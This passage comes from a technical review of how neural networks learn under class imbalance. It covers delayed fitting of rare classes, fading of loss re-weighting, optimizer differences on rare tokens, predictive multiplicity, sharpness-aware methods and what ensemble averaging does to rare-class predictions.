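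The majority-adverse zone is tiny under strong imbalance. If τ is an upper bound on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and δ is a lower bound on the curvature of the majority's loss near its stationary points, where its gradient is zero, then the whole zone lies within 2τ/δ of those points. A network with random initial parameters almost certainly starts outside the zone and reaches it only when it has nearly finished learning the majority. Outside the zone, the minority's loss may also fall, but this is not guaranteed. The proof requires curvature in every direction at each stationary point. The paper justifies this assumption by citing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include.

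Each stationary point of L₁ has a stationary point of the full loss at most 4τ/δ away. Bachoc and colleagues call the majority-only solution stereotypical and the nearby full-loss solution representative. Training can take a long time to move from the first to the second because the gradient between them is so small. To measure this, Bachoc and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the majority images of a two-class task with about 3 per cent minority images, then continued training on all the images. The second stage took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs, yet the parameter vector moved by only 0.6 per cent of its length.

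They also measured the delay in ordinary training. They kept between 1 and 80 per cent of the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class and all the images of the other nine. The catch-up overcost is how many more epochs the rare class took than the training set as a whole to reach 90 per cent training accuracy, as a percentage of the epochs the whole set took.

| Network | Parameters | 1% kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
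|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 543,000 | 450 | 275 | 166 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292 | 164 | 113 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145 | 90 | 64 | 0 |

With 50 images in the rare class, ResNet-18 needed nearly four times as many epochs to fit that class as to reach 90 per cent overall accuracy. Someone watching only overall accuracy would have no reason to continue, because those 50 images are about 0.1 per cent of the data. When the overall threshold is 99 per cent, fitting the rare class takes 61 per cent more epochs than reaching the threshold, so the gap depends heavily on how far training has already gone.

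Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training. That makes sense for fitting the rare class, but the table measures only this fit, not whether the changes help on new images.

### Memorising the tail

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, followed both phases on 30 two-class tabular data sets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 129. They trained fully connected networks on 80 per cent of each data set for at least 250 epochs and tested on the rest. For comparison, they trained on three balanced pairs of classes, and the networks learned both classes in each pair at the same pace.

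On the imbalanced data, training accuracy on the common class reached at least 99 per cent within three epochs. On the rare class it mostly fell to zero, then recovered and eventually reached 100 per cent. Test accuracy generally remained lower on the rare class than on the common class, and the gap tended to widen with the imbalance ratio. The networks had fitted the rare training examples without learning much that applied to new ones.

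The exceptions suggest that the imbalance ratio is not the only cause. One data set with a ratio of about 100 showed no early drop and no test gap, because its two classes form well-separated clusters. Another, with a ratio of 111 and about 1,300 rare examples, also avoided the drop. A data set with a ratio of 39 but only seven rare examples did show the drop. Test rates for such small sets are very noisy, since a test split of one fifth holds only one or two of the seven examples. Duplicating rare examples at random until the classes were equal in size generally raised the rare class's test accuracy, but it usually lowered the common class's accuracy and left a large gap on the most imbalanced sets.

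A perfect fit can go wrong in this way even in a very simple setting. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, study a linear classifier with far more parameters than training examples, on data where each class is a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. Such a classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. Scaling up its weights then always lowers the cross-entropy further, though never to zero. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights nevertheless approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training points.

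With very many dimensions, this solution has a simple form. To compare a tail class with a head class, it adds up the tail's training examples, subtracts the sum of the head's, and scores a new example by how well it lines up with the result. The sums contain noise as well as signal, and the head's sum contains more of it because it has more terms. For a tail class with N_t examples and a head class with N_h, the chance that a new tail example scores higher for the head class is

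Q( s · N_t / √(N_t + N_h) ),

where s is the strength of the tail's signal and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With s = 1 and five tail examples, the formula gives the errors in the middle column below.

| Head examples | Tail error, maximum margin | Tail error, adjusted margins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 41% | 1.3% |

The tail has the same five examples in every row. Adding head examples makes the standard solution nearly useless on the tail, while its error on the head falls almost to zero. Mor and Carmon describe the rare-class classifier as dominated by noise from majority examples.

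The right-hand column comes from a modified loss that enforces a larger margin for smaller classes. With the best setting, this amounts to comparing the class averages instead of the sums, and extra head examples then help the tail a little. Both solutions classify every training example correctly, so the problem in this model comes from which perfect fit the training method picks rather than from perfect fitting itself. If the classifier also learns an offset for each class, the standard solution does even worse, and its error on the worst class approaches 100 per cent as the number of dimensions grows.

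The formula closely matches simulations of the same kind of data. Its predictions were also fairly accurate for a kernel classifier on imbalanced CIFAR-10, but only partly accurate when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned a large pre-trained network, where training also changes the features. The model describes a fixed representation, so it cannot account for poor features of a tail class.

### Under-fitting first, over-fitting later

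Papers disagree about whether networks under-fit or over-fit rare classes, and much of the disagreement is about timing. A network under-fits a rare class early in training, and still does at the end if the training budget is too small. With enough steps and parameters, it later over-fits the class. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary networks were still in the under-fitting phase, while Yuan's class-balanced runs had probably passed it.

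Li and Zhang's argument concerns solutions that fit scarce data equally well, so it applies only once networks have fitted the tail images. Networks that stop training earlier under-fit the tail because the head's gradient is larger whatever the random seed. The members of an ensemble of these networks will therefore probably all under-fit the tail.

### Why re-weighting the loss fades

Weighting the loss by class can strengthen a rare class's weak gradient, but the effect on predictions can fade as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to separate cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly changed how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had vanished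 for most weights. Networks with different weights agreed about as often (82 per cent) as networks that differed only in their random seed (78 per cent), although the first figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which are steadier than single networks.

The reason lies in the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Let the margin m of a training image be the lead of the correct class's logit over its rival's. Once m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight of 100 turns it into

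100 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6)).

The weight adds a fixed 4.6 to the margin. When margins are around 5, this moves the boundary between the classes a long way. But a network that classifies every training example correctly keeps lowering its loss by increasing all its margins, and when they reach 100, the extra 4.6 barely moves the boundary.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution whatever the weights, provided they are bounded. The gap to that solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, and the weights affect only the constant factor. Because log t grows slowly, the weights can matter for a long time. Byrd and Lipton saw this with the language model BERT, whose predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under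 extreme weights. People usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, so the weights may well still affect its predictions when training ends.

This explains why re-weighting helps in some published experiments. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's digit experiment, with weights inversely proportional to class size, the network was improving evenly on common and rare digits by step 70. In their simplified model, weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size make the model learn to distinguish common classes from each other and rare classes from each other at exactly the same speed, but it ends at the same solution with or without weights.

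Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small, restored some of the effect of weighting the loss by class, presumably because it stops the margins from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They point out that the strength of the class correction then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with classes. Discarding examples of one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change.

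Later papers found other conditions under which weights keep their effect. One is a loss that falls like m^(−a) instead of e^(−m) as the margin m grows. A weight of 100 is then equivalent to dividing the margin by 100^(1/a), a constant factor that still matters at large margins. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that the final linear classifier depends on the weights under such losses, and reports that they also help neural networks that fit all their training data. Mor and Carmon note that adding class-frequency terms to the logits during training has the same weakness as re-weighting, because a fixed offset also becomes negligible as margins grow. Subtracting the offsets after training avoids the problem.

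Another condition is data that the model cannot separate. This is common when one freezes a trained network and retrains only its last layer, which has few parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that gives two classes equal error in this case, for squared loss and bell-shaped classes. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The right weight is

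(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but the weight that equalises the errors is 7. No weight does so if δ is 2π or more, so when a class has a 5 per cent share, the retraining set needs more than ten examples per feature. On a data set of celebrity faces, the best weight also grew as the number of retraining images shrank.

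### Rare words, where under-fitting persists

In the image benchmarks, the tail is a small part of the data, and a network usually trains for hundreds of epochs. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) out of tens of thousands, most of which are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the rare tokens together make up a large share of the text.

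In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and grouped tokens by frequency, with each group covering about 10 per cent of the text. They tracked the training loss on each group. SGD barely reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, reduced the loss on all groups.

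They explain the gap with a toy problem in which each class k has a single parameter wₖ, a loss of ½wₖ², and a frequency πₖ. Gradient descent with step size η gives, after t steps,

wₖ(t) = (1 − η · πₖ)^t · wₖ(0).

The most frequent class limits the step size η to about 1/π₁, because larger steps make training unstable. At that step size, the most frequent class is fitted after one step, while a class 1,000 times rarer closes 0.1 per cent of its remaining distance per step and needs about 700 steps to get halfway. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so the size of its updates does not depend on πₖ and all classes move at the same speed.

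The effect also appears with images. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both. The same gap appeared on a subset of ImageNet with class frequencies proportional to 1/k. Some of these experiments used all the data at every step, so small batches are not the cause. Larger loss weights for rare classes could improve SGD. This makes sense here because the network is far from fitting all the data, so the weights have not yet lost their effect.

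However, Adam does not always remove the delay. Mustapha and colleagues and Zhao and Thrampoulidis both used Adam, and their networks still learned the rare classes late. In preliminary runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, Bachoc and colleagues found a relative delay similar to that of plain gradient descent. One possible reason is that the toy problem gives each class its own parameter, which is roughly true of a network's last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In earlier layers, the classes share parameters, so the combined gradient mostly has the same sign as the head classes' gradient, and rescaling the step does not change that sign.

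*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to Muon, a newer method that treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the size of the update across its directions. The paper bounds how long idealised versions of these methods take to leave the region where training benefits the majority whatever the minority is. This time grows much more slowly with imbalance for idealised Adam and Muon than for plain gradient descent. Leaving the region means only that training has begun to favour some possible minority, not necessarily the real one. In the experiments, AdamW and Muon both outperformed SGD on minority data in language, tabular and image tasks, and which of the two did better depended on the task.

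Other comparisons favour Muon over Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that, in a task of learning facts that occur with very unequal frequency, Muon had almost finished learning the rare groups after 5,000 steps, while Adam still had a gap between common and rare ones. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) links the advantage to the curvature of the loss, and the difference in curvature between the two methods grew by a factor of 1.8 as synthetic text was made more imbalanced. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compared four methods on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which half the classes had 20 times as many images as the rest, and Muon did best on the rare classes. But the rare classes in that CIFAR-10 set have 250 images each, while the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT has five, so the result is weak evidence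 about classes that small.

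## Why few examples leave many equally good solutions

Li and Zhang's argument depends on several networks fitting the rare training images in different ways. Many networks must fit the training data equally well, training must reach more than one of them, and those networks must disagree about rare classes in complementary ways. Simple counting supports the first condition. The other two are harder to establish, partly because "equally good" usually refers to the total training loss, which hardly depends on the rare classes.

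### What five images can rule out

Suppose a feature of a species, such as bill length, varies between photographs with standard deviation σ. The mean over n photographs has a standard error of σ/√n, which is 0.045σ for 500 photographs and 0.447σ for five.

The same gap appears for features that are either present or absent. If a share r of a species' photographs show a white wing patch, the chance that n random photographs all show it is rⁿ. If every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally plausible in advance, then after five patches in five photographs there is still a 5 per cent chance that r is below 0.05^(1/6), or 0.61. After 500 in 500, the corresponding limit is 0.05^(1/501), or 0.99. Five patches in five photographs are also (0.95/0.70)⁵, or about 4.6, times as likely if r is 0.95 as if it is 0.70, while 500 in 500 are about 10⁶⁶ times as likely.

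This uncertainty can lead classifiers to make different predictions. Suppose all five training photographs of the species show both the wing patch and an unusually long bill. One network can recognise the species by the patch and another by the bill, and both fit the five photographs perfectly. They will disagree about a new photograph in which leaves cover the bill. If the bill is hidden in one photograph in ten, it would be hidden in about 50 of 500 training photographs, and the loss on those would push a network away from relying on the bill alone. With five photographs, there is a 59 per cent chance that the bill is visible in all of them.

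These counts overstate how much the solutions can vary, because classes share every layer except the last. On CIFAR-100-LT, more than 10,000 images of other classes shape the features that the shared layers compute. If several common species also have wing patches, most networks will probably learn to detect them. The five images then mainly determine how the last layer uses features learned from other classes.

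### Which solutions training finds

Separately trained models may all reach the same solution even if many exist. The linear classifier that Mor and Carmon studied can separate its training classes in infinitely many ways, but gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary from any starting point. After long training, the members of an ensemble of such classifiers would be nearly identical.

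Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 and repeated some of the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared networks by the angle between their parameter vectors and by their churn, the share of images on which two networks predict different classes. Networks trained from separate random starting points had almost perpendicular parameter vectors and gave clearly different predictions, while snapshots from a single training run gave similar predictions.

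They also sampled new networks around one trained solution, as many practical approximations to the posterior do. These samples could be far from the solution in parameter space and still make nearly the same predictions as it did. The table gives the divergence between five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The divergence adds up how far each network's class probabilities are from the average of all five, so it is zero if the networks agree.

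| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starting points | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one training run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve around one solution, five main directions | 0.087 |
| Bell curve around one solution, each parameter separately | 0.034 |

Networks with similar loss also differed in their predictions. Fort and colleagues built a curved path between two trained networks along which the loss stayed low. Accuracy hardly changed along the path, but the predictions did. They also varied the initial weights and the order of the training images separately. Both changes led to different predictions, but changing the initial weights had the larger effect.

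These results support the idea of many solutions but not the link to scarcity. Every class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and the networks still disagreed, so a network with many parameters can have several solutions even when no class is rare. Li and Zhang's argument requires scarcity to increase the disagreement, which Fort and colleagues did not test. Their networks also trained on the same images, so the experiment leaves out the variation that different training samples would add.

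Showing that disagreement is wider on the tail takes some care, because less accurate networks disagree more by default. Fort and colleagues derive how often two networks would disagree if their answers were unrelated. For two networks with accuracy a on C classes, the share is

2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² · (C − 2)/(C − 1).

With the accuracies from Yuan's runs on CIFAR-100-LT, the formula limits churn to 55 per cent on head classes and 98 per cent on tail classes, so higher churn on the tail could reflect low accuracy alone. Fort and colleagues allow for this by dividing churn by the error rate, which changes the limits to 1.66 for the head and 1.10 for the tail and reverses their order. The formula also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over all classes, but networks mostly mistake tail images for a few similar head classes. Even in the balanced experiments, independently trained networks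 disagreed less than this limit, so they shared some of their mistakes.

Later posterior methods build on this picture of separate solutions. Li and Zhang describe a deep network's posterior as multimodal, with many separate peaks, and their method includes a term that pushes particles apart so that they don't collapse into the same solution.

### Near-equivalent models on imbalanced data

Research on tabular data offers more direct evidence about imbalance. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when many models are about equally accurate on one data set. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the loss of the best model, called the reference model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the case where some model in this set contradicts the reference model on at least one training example. This can occur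 even when ε is zero. Two networks that both classify every training image correctly cannot contradict each other on those images, so for deep networks one has to count contradictions on new images.

Three measures describe how severe the multiplicity is:

- Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one competing model contradicts the reference model.
- Discrepancy is the share of examples on which the most deviant competing model contradicts it.
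- Obscurity is the share that the average competing model contradicts.

Suppose four competing models predict five examples. One differs from the reference on example 1, another on examples 1 and 2, a third on example 3, and the last on none. The ambiguity is 3/5, the discrepancy 2/5 and the obscurity 4/20.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) comes closest to testing the claim about rare classes. It covers seven data sets of different sizes and degrees of imbalance. In those with few positive examples, multiplicity often occurred on the positive examples, which are the rare class. On a breast cancer data set, 35.3 per cent of the risk estimates varied by at least 20 per cent between near-optimal models. The amount of multiplicity depended considerably on whether the competing models had to match on loss or on AUC (the probability that a model scores a random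 positive example above a random negative one).

Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, asked what happens when one balances the training data first. They used 20 two-class data sets with imbalance ratios from 1.54 to 129.53. The smallest rare class has about 32 examples. For each data set, an automatic tool trained tree-based models with different settings, and those within a tolerance of 0.05 formed the Rashomon set. The balancing methods were:

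- random oversampling, which duplicates rare examples
- SMOTE, which creates synthetic ones between neighbouring rare examples
- random undersampling, which discards common examples
- near miss, which keeps only the common examples closest to the rare class.

Balancing raised both discrepancy and obscurity on the untouched test sets, even when it was partial and left up to 1.25 common examples for each rare one.

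Their larger study, *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (2024), covered 21 data sets and ten balancing methods. All ten raised the typical discrepancy and obscurity above the levels for the original data, and the differences between methods were significant (p < 0.0001 for both measures). Undersampling and near miss tended to produce slightly higher obscurity than the others, possibly because they discard data. Filtering out uninformative variables made the results look more consistent in the plots, but a test across the filtering methods showed no significant difference.

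Balancing may increase multiplicity because it gives a few rare examples more influence over the model, which would fit the argument about scarcity. But it also makes models predict the rare class more often, which gives them more opportunities to disagree. When 1 per cent of examples are rare, most models label nearly everything common and therefore agree, so the low multiplicity on the original data could come from models making the same mistake on rare examples.

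The size of the disagreement also raises doubts about how similar the models were. In the larger study, the typical discrepancy was about 0.55 before filtering. When two models disagree about an example, at least one of them is wrong, so their churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. At 0.55, one of the two models must have been wrong on at least 27 per cent of examples. On 16 of the 21 data sets, a model that always predicts the common class is wrong on less than 20 per cent. The tolerance therefore probably applied to a ranking measure such as AUC, which Cavus and Biecek use for performance gains. Two models can rank examples equally well and still place the cut-off between the classes very differently. Cavus and Biecek's models also differed in type and settings, so some of the variety came from design choices that the members of a deep ensemble share.

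### Equal total loss, unequal tail loss

Any tolerance on the total loss constrains the tail classes very loosely. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, the smallest class has 5 of the 10,847 training images. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on each of those five, its average loss is only about 0.001 higher than if it had fitted them perfectly. A network that misclassifies every image in the 31 smallest classes and gets the rest right still has a training error rate below 0.05.

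In *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) examined the loss of each class separately using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss in different directions around a trained network. The slope is zero at both minima and saddle points, but the loss does not curve downwards in any direction at a minimum, while at a saddle point it curves downwards in some directions and upwards in others.

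Rangwani and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, with ordinary cross-entropy up to epoch 160 and inverse-frequency weights after that. The network appeared to be at a minimum of both the average loss over all images and the loss on the largest class, which has 5,000 images. For a tail class with 83 images, the loss and its slope were both low, but the Hessian had many negative eigenvalues, so they conclude that the network had converged to a saddle point of that class's loss. For some classes, the negative curvature appeared only after re-weighting began.

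The average loss hides this because it weights each class by its number of images, and these 83 images are only 0.7 per cent of the training set. Suppose that, in some direction, the class's loss has a curvature of −10 and the loss on the other images has a curvature of +0.1. The curvature of the average loss is then 0.0067 · (−10) + 0.9933 · 0.1, or about +0.03, which looks like a minimum. A step of length 0.1 in that direction would lower the tail class's loss by 0.05 and raise the average loss by less than 0.0002. Solutions with almost the same average loss can therefore differ in how well they fit the tail. However, the tail loss was already low at the saddle point, so little training loss was left to remove. The practical question is whether solutions with different curvature generalise differently.

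Curvature also complicates the counting argument. Consider a direction in parameter space that affects only one class. Close to a minimum, the posterior in that direction is roughly a bell curve with standard deviation

1 / √(n · λ),

where n is the number of images in the class and λ is the curvature of its average loss. At equal curvature, five images leave ten times the spread of 500. But Rangwani and colleagues found much larger maximum curvature for the tail class than for the head class. If the tail's curvature were 100 times larger, the higher curvature would cancel the effect of having fewer images. In a direction of negative curvature, the formula does not apply at all. Few directions in a real network affect only one class, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that one cannot infer a broad posterior from the number of images alone.

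### Training for flatter solutions

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low under small parameter changes by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters. At each step it moves the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Each step therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one.

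Rangwani and colleagues argue that SAM helps a network escape the saddle points of tail classes. They show that it multiplies the mean squared size of the gradient in the most negatively curved direction by (1 + ρλ)², where λ is the curvature in that direction. With λ = −10, a radius ρ of 0.5 gives a factor of 16, but a radius of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.25, which would make escape harder. Consistent with this, tail accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT rose from 63 per cent at ρ = 0.05 to 73 per cent at ρ = 0.8. However, the derivation uses an approximation that is accurate only for small ρ, so it is only suggestive at the large values where the method works.

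On CIFAR-100-LT, adding SAM to deferred re-weighting raised tail accuracy from 14.7 to 20.7 per cent, and on ImageNet-LT from 21.6 to 28.1 per cent. Adding noise to the gradient, an older way of escaping saddle points, also improved tail accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT, but by less than SAM did. SAM without any re-weighting did not improve tail accuracy, because the gradient that determines its uphill step comes mostly from head classes.

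Later methods change how SAM treats each class. ImbSAM applies it only to the tail classes, and CC-SAM gives each class its own radius. *Focal-SAM* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that ImbSAM makes the loss sharper for head classes and that CC-SAM can take 15 times as long per epoch as SAM. Focal-SAM multiplies each class's sharpness penalty by (1 − π)^γ, where π is the class's share of the training data, so rarer classes get a larger penalty. It took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as SAM. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100.

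| Method | Cross-entropy, tail | Cross-entropy, all | Logit adjustment, medium | Logit adjustment, tail | Logit adjustment, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpness term | 9.0 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| SAM | 7.0 | 42.2 | 52.2 | 32.2 | 50.0 |
| ImbSAM | 9.6 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 31.0 | 47.3 |
| CC-SAM | 9.0 | 42.7 | 51.9 | 32.3 | 50.1 |
| Focal-SAM | 8.9 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 50.7 |

Logit adjustment adds almost 20 points on the tail, and the best sharpness method adds about four more. Later refinements of SAM add a few tenths of a point on the tail. Medium classes gain about ten points from SAM, more than twice as much as the tail, so saddle points in the tail are unlikely to fully explain its benefit. When Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only a small part of a large pre-trained model, SAM and its variants changed tail accuracy by at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-100-LT and 0.8 points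 on ImageNet-LT.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *From Perturbation Correction to Geometry-Aware Sampling*, use a sampler that draws more training images from classes it has rarely drawn so far and fewer from classes whose loss rises sharply under SAM's uphill step. They report 10.85 points more tail accuracy than Focal-SAM on CIFAR-100-LT, but that comparison is probably with Focal-SAM under plain cross-entropy. When they varied the warm-up length, tail accuracy was between 13 and 21 per cent, below the 28.6 per cent that logit adjustment reached without a sharpness term.

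These results mean that solutions with similar training loss can differ by several points in tail accuracy, and that ordinary training tends to find the worse ones. Adding ensemble members trained in the same way would give more solutions of the same kind. A true posterior would in principle do somewhat better, because it gives more probability to flat regions, which contain more low-loss parameter settings than sharp ones. A deep ensemble weights its members equally, so it doesn't make this adjustment.

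### Where each class would like the parameters to be

A single network has to serve all the classes, and the parameters that suit one class may not suit another. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (2026), trained a network twice from the same starting point, once on only the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT and once on all the classes. The tail-only run ended in a flat region of the loss landscape, while the run on all the classes ended in a different, sharper region. They also tracked feature quality, which measures how well separated the classes are and how tightly the images of each class cluster. In the run on all the classes, feature quality on the tail peaked at epoch 120 and then declined, while it kept improving on the head.

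The picture of the two end points projects hundreds of thousands of dimensions onto two, for one baseline method, so it is weak evidence about real distances. It also compares networks trained on different data, which would probably end at different points anyway. The decline in tail features is better evidence because it occurs within one run.

Their remedy stores the parameters at which each class had its best features, groups classes with similar stored parameters, and penalises moves away from the points that suit the other groups. It also uses a version of SAM whose uphill step leaves out the direction shared by all classes, which the head classes dominate. On a strong baseline, accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images rose from 32.9 to 34.9 per cent. Ordinary SAM reached 34.5 on the same baseline, so most of the gain does not depend on separate convergence points. With plain cross-entropy,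 the full method raised accuracy on these rare classes only from 9.1 to 9.7 per cent, but raised it on the head classes from 65.2 to 71.8.

Whichever geometric explanation is right, a run that trains past the best epoch for the tail classes will lose tail features regardless of its random seed. Ensemble members on the same schedule would probably all train too long for those classes.

### Errors that every solution shares

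Overshooting is one way in which networks with very different parameters can make the same mistake. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives a clearer example. It analyses a simplified network that keeps only the last layer's weights and the features that feed into it, and lets both vary freely. Each majority class has n_A images and each minority class has n_B, so the imbalance ratio is R = n_A/n_B.

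As R grows, the weight vectors of the minority classes move closer together. Above a threshold R₀, they point in the same direction and have about the same length. The paper calls this minority collapse. The majority classes dominate the loss, so the best solution spreads their weight vectors apart and leaves the minority vectors less separated. A class's logit is the product of its weight vector and the image's features, so two classes with identical vectors get identical logits on every image, and the network cannot tell them apart. Even below the threshold, the probabilities of the minority classes can be too close for reliable classification.

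This model has infinitely many optimal solutions, because rotating all the features and weight vectors together leaves every logit unchanged. Two networks trained from different starting points could therefore have very different parameters but make identical predictions, with the same collapse in both, so averaging their predictions would change nothing. Fort and colleagues count two solutions as different only if their predictions differ.

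Training networks from different random seeds exposes only part of the possible error. Different seeds can lead networks to recognise a rare species by different features, as in the wing patch and bill example, but every network still trains on the same five photographs. If a new photograph shows a variant missing from all five, the networks may all assign it to the same common species, in which case churn on that photograph is zero even though every network is wrong. High churn doesn't guarantee useful variety either, since three networks can give three different wrong answers about a rare bird.

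## What averaging does to a rare-class probability

Suppose a head class has 100 times as many training images as a tail class, and three separately trained networks classify the same photograph from the tail class. With only these two classes, the tail class's log-odds z are its logit minus the head class's logit, and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Networks A, B and C give log-odds of −3, −1 and +1. An ensemble can average the three probabilities, or it can average the log-odds and convert the result into a probability.

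| | Log-odds | Tail probability | Tail probability after adding log 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −3 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Network B | −1 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Network C | +1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Average of the probabilities | | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Average of the log-odds | −1 | 0.27 | 0.97 |

In this example, both averages are below one half, so the ensemble still picks the head class. The logit adjustment for a balanced test set adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the tail-class logit, which changes the decision to the tail class for every network and both averages.

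Averaging can do more when there are many classes. Suppose an example belongs to a tail class, and three networks each give that class 0.4 and a different head class 0.6. All three are wrong, but the averaged probabilities are 0.4 for the tail class and 0.2 for each head class, so the ensemble is right. This requires the networks to agree about the tail class and disagree about the head classes. If they all favor the same head class, the averages stay at 0.4 and 0.6, as in the two-class case, and the ensemble is wrong too.

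### Why the log loss falls

Let pₘ be the probability that member m gives the correct class. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, and taking logarithms gives

−log( (1/M) Σₘ pₘ ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ ( −log pₘ ).

The left side is the ensemble's cross-entropy loss on the image, and the right side is the average loss of its members. This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because −log p is convex. If the photograph shows the tail species, the three networks have losses of 3.05, 1.31 and 0.31, an average of 1.56, while the ensemble's loss is 1.05. If it shows the head species, the average loss is 0.56 and the ensemble's is 0.43.

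*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) writes the inequality as an identity, in which the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus the "Jensen gap". The paper uses this gap to measure how much the members' predictions differ. In the example, the gap is 0.51 if the tail species is correct and 0.13 if the head species is.

Averaging log-odds also never gives a higher loss than the members' average loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits too. In this example, its loss is 0.25 below that average whichever class is correct. So averaging probabilities gives a lower loss than averaging log-odds if the tail class is correct, and a higher loss if the head class is.

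The guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member can still have a lower loss. Network C alone has a loss of 0.31 on the tail photograph, much lower than the ensemble's. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *When are ensembles really effective?* that a majority vote can be wrong up to twice as often as its average member.

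They describe such cases as pathological, but a rare class can come close to one. Suppose five networks classify ten photographs of a tail species, and each network classifies a different two correctly, giving it a recall of 20 per cent. Four networks are then wrong on each photograph, and if those four choose the same head class, the majority vote is wrong on all ten.

Theisen and colleagues rule this out for ensembles that meet a condition they call competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an example. For every t between 0 and ½, examples with W between t and ½ must be at least as common as examples with W between ½ and 1 − t. They prove that a competent ensemble is never worse than its average member. The condition held on every task they checked, but each check pooled all of the task's test examples. In the bird example, W is 0.8 on every photograph, so the condition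 fails. It can easily fail on a tail class that most networks get wrong, even if it holds for the whole test set.

### Variance shrinks and shared error stays

One can split the log-odds that member m gives an image into three parts:

zₘ = z* + b + eₘ,

where z* is the right value for the test data, b is an error that all members share, and eₘ is the member's own error, which depends on its random seed. Averaging M members gives z* + b plus the average of the eₘ. If the individual errors are independent with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/M, while b does not change however large M is.

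The log-odds of networks A, B and C have a standard deviation of 2. Averaging three such networks reduces it to about 1.2, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.2. If the networks scatter around −1, the average of a larger ensemble tends to be closer to −1. If the right value for a balanced test set is 3.6, the shared error b is −4.6, the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Errors that come from training on the same five photographs are also part of b.

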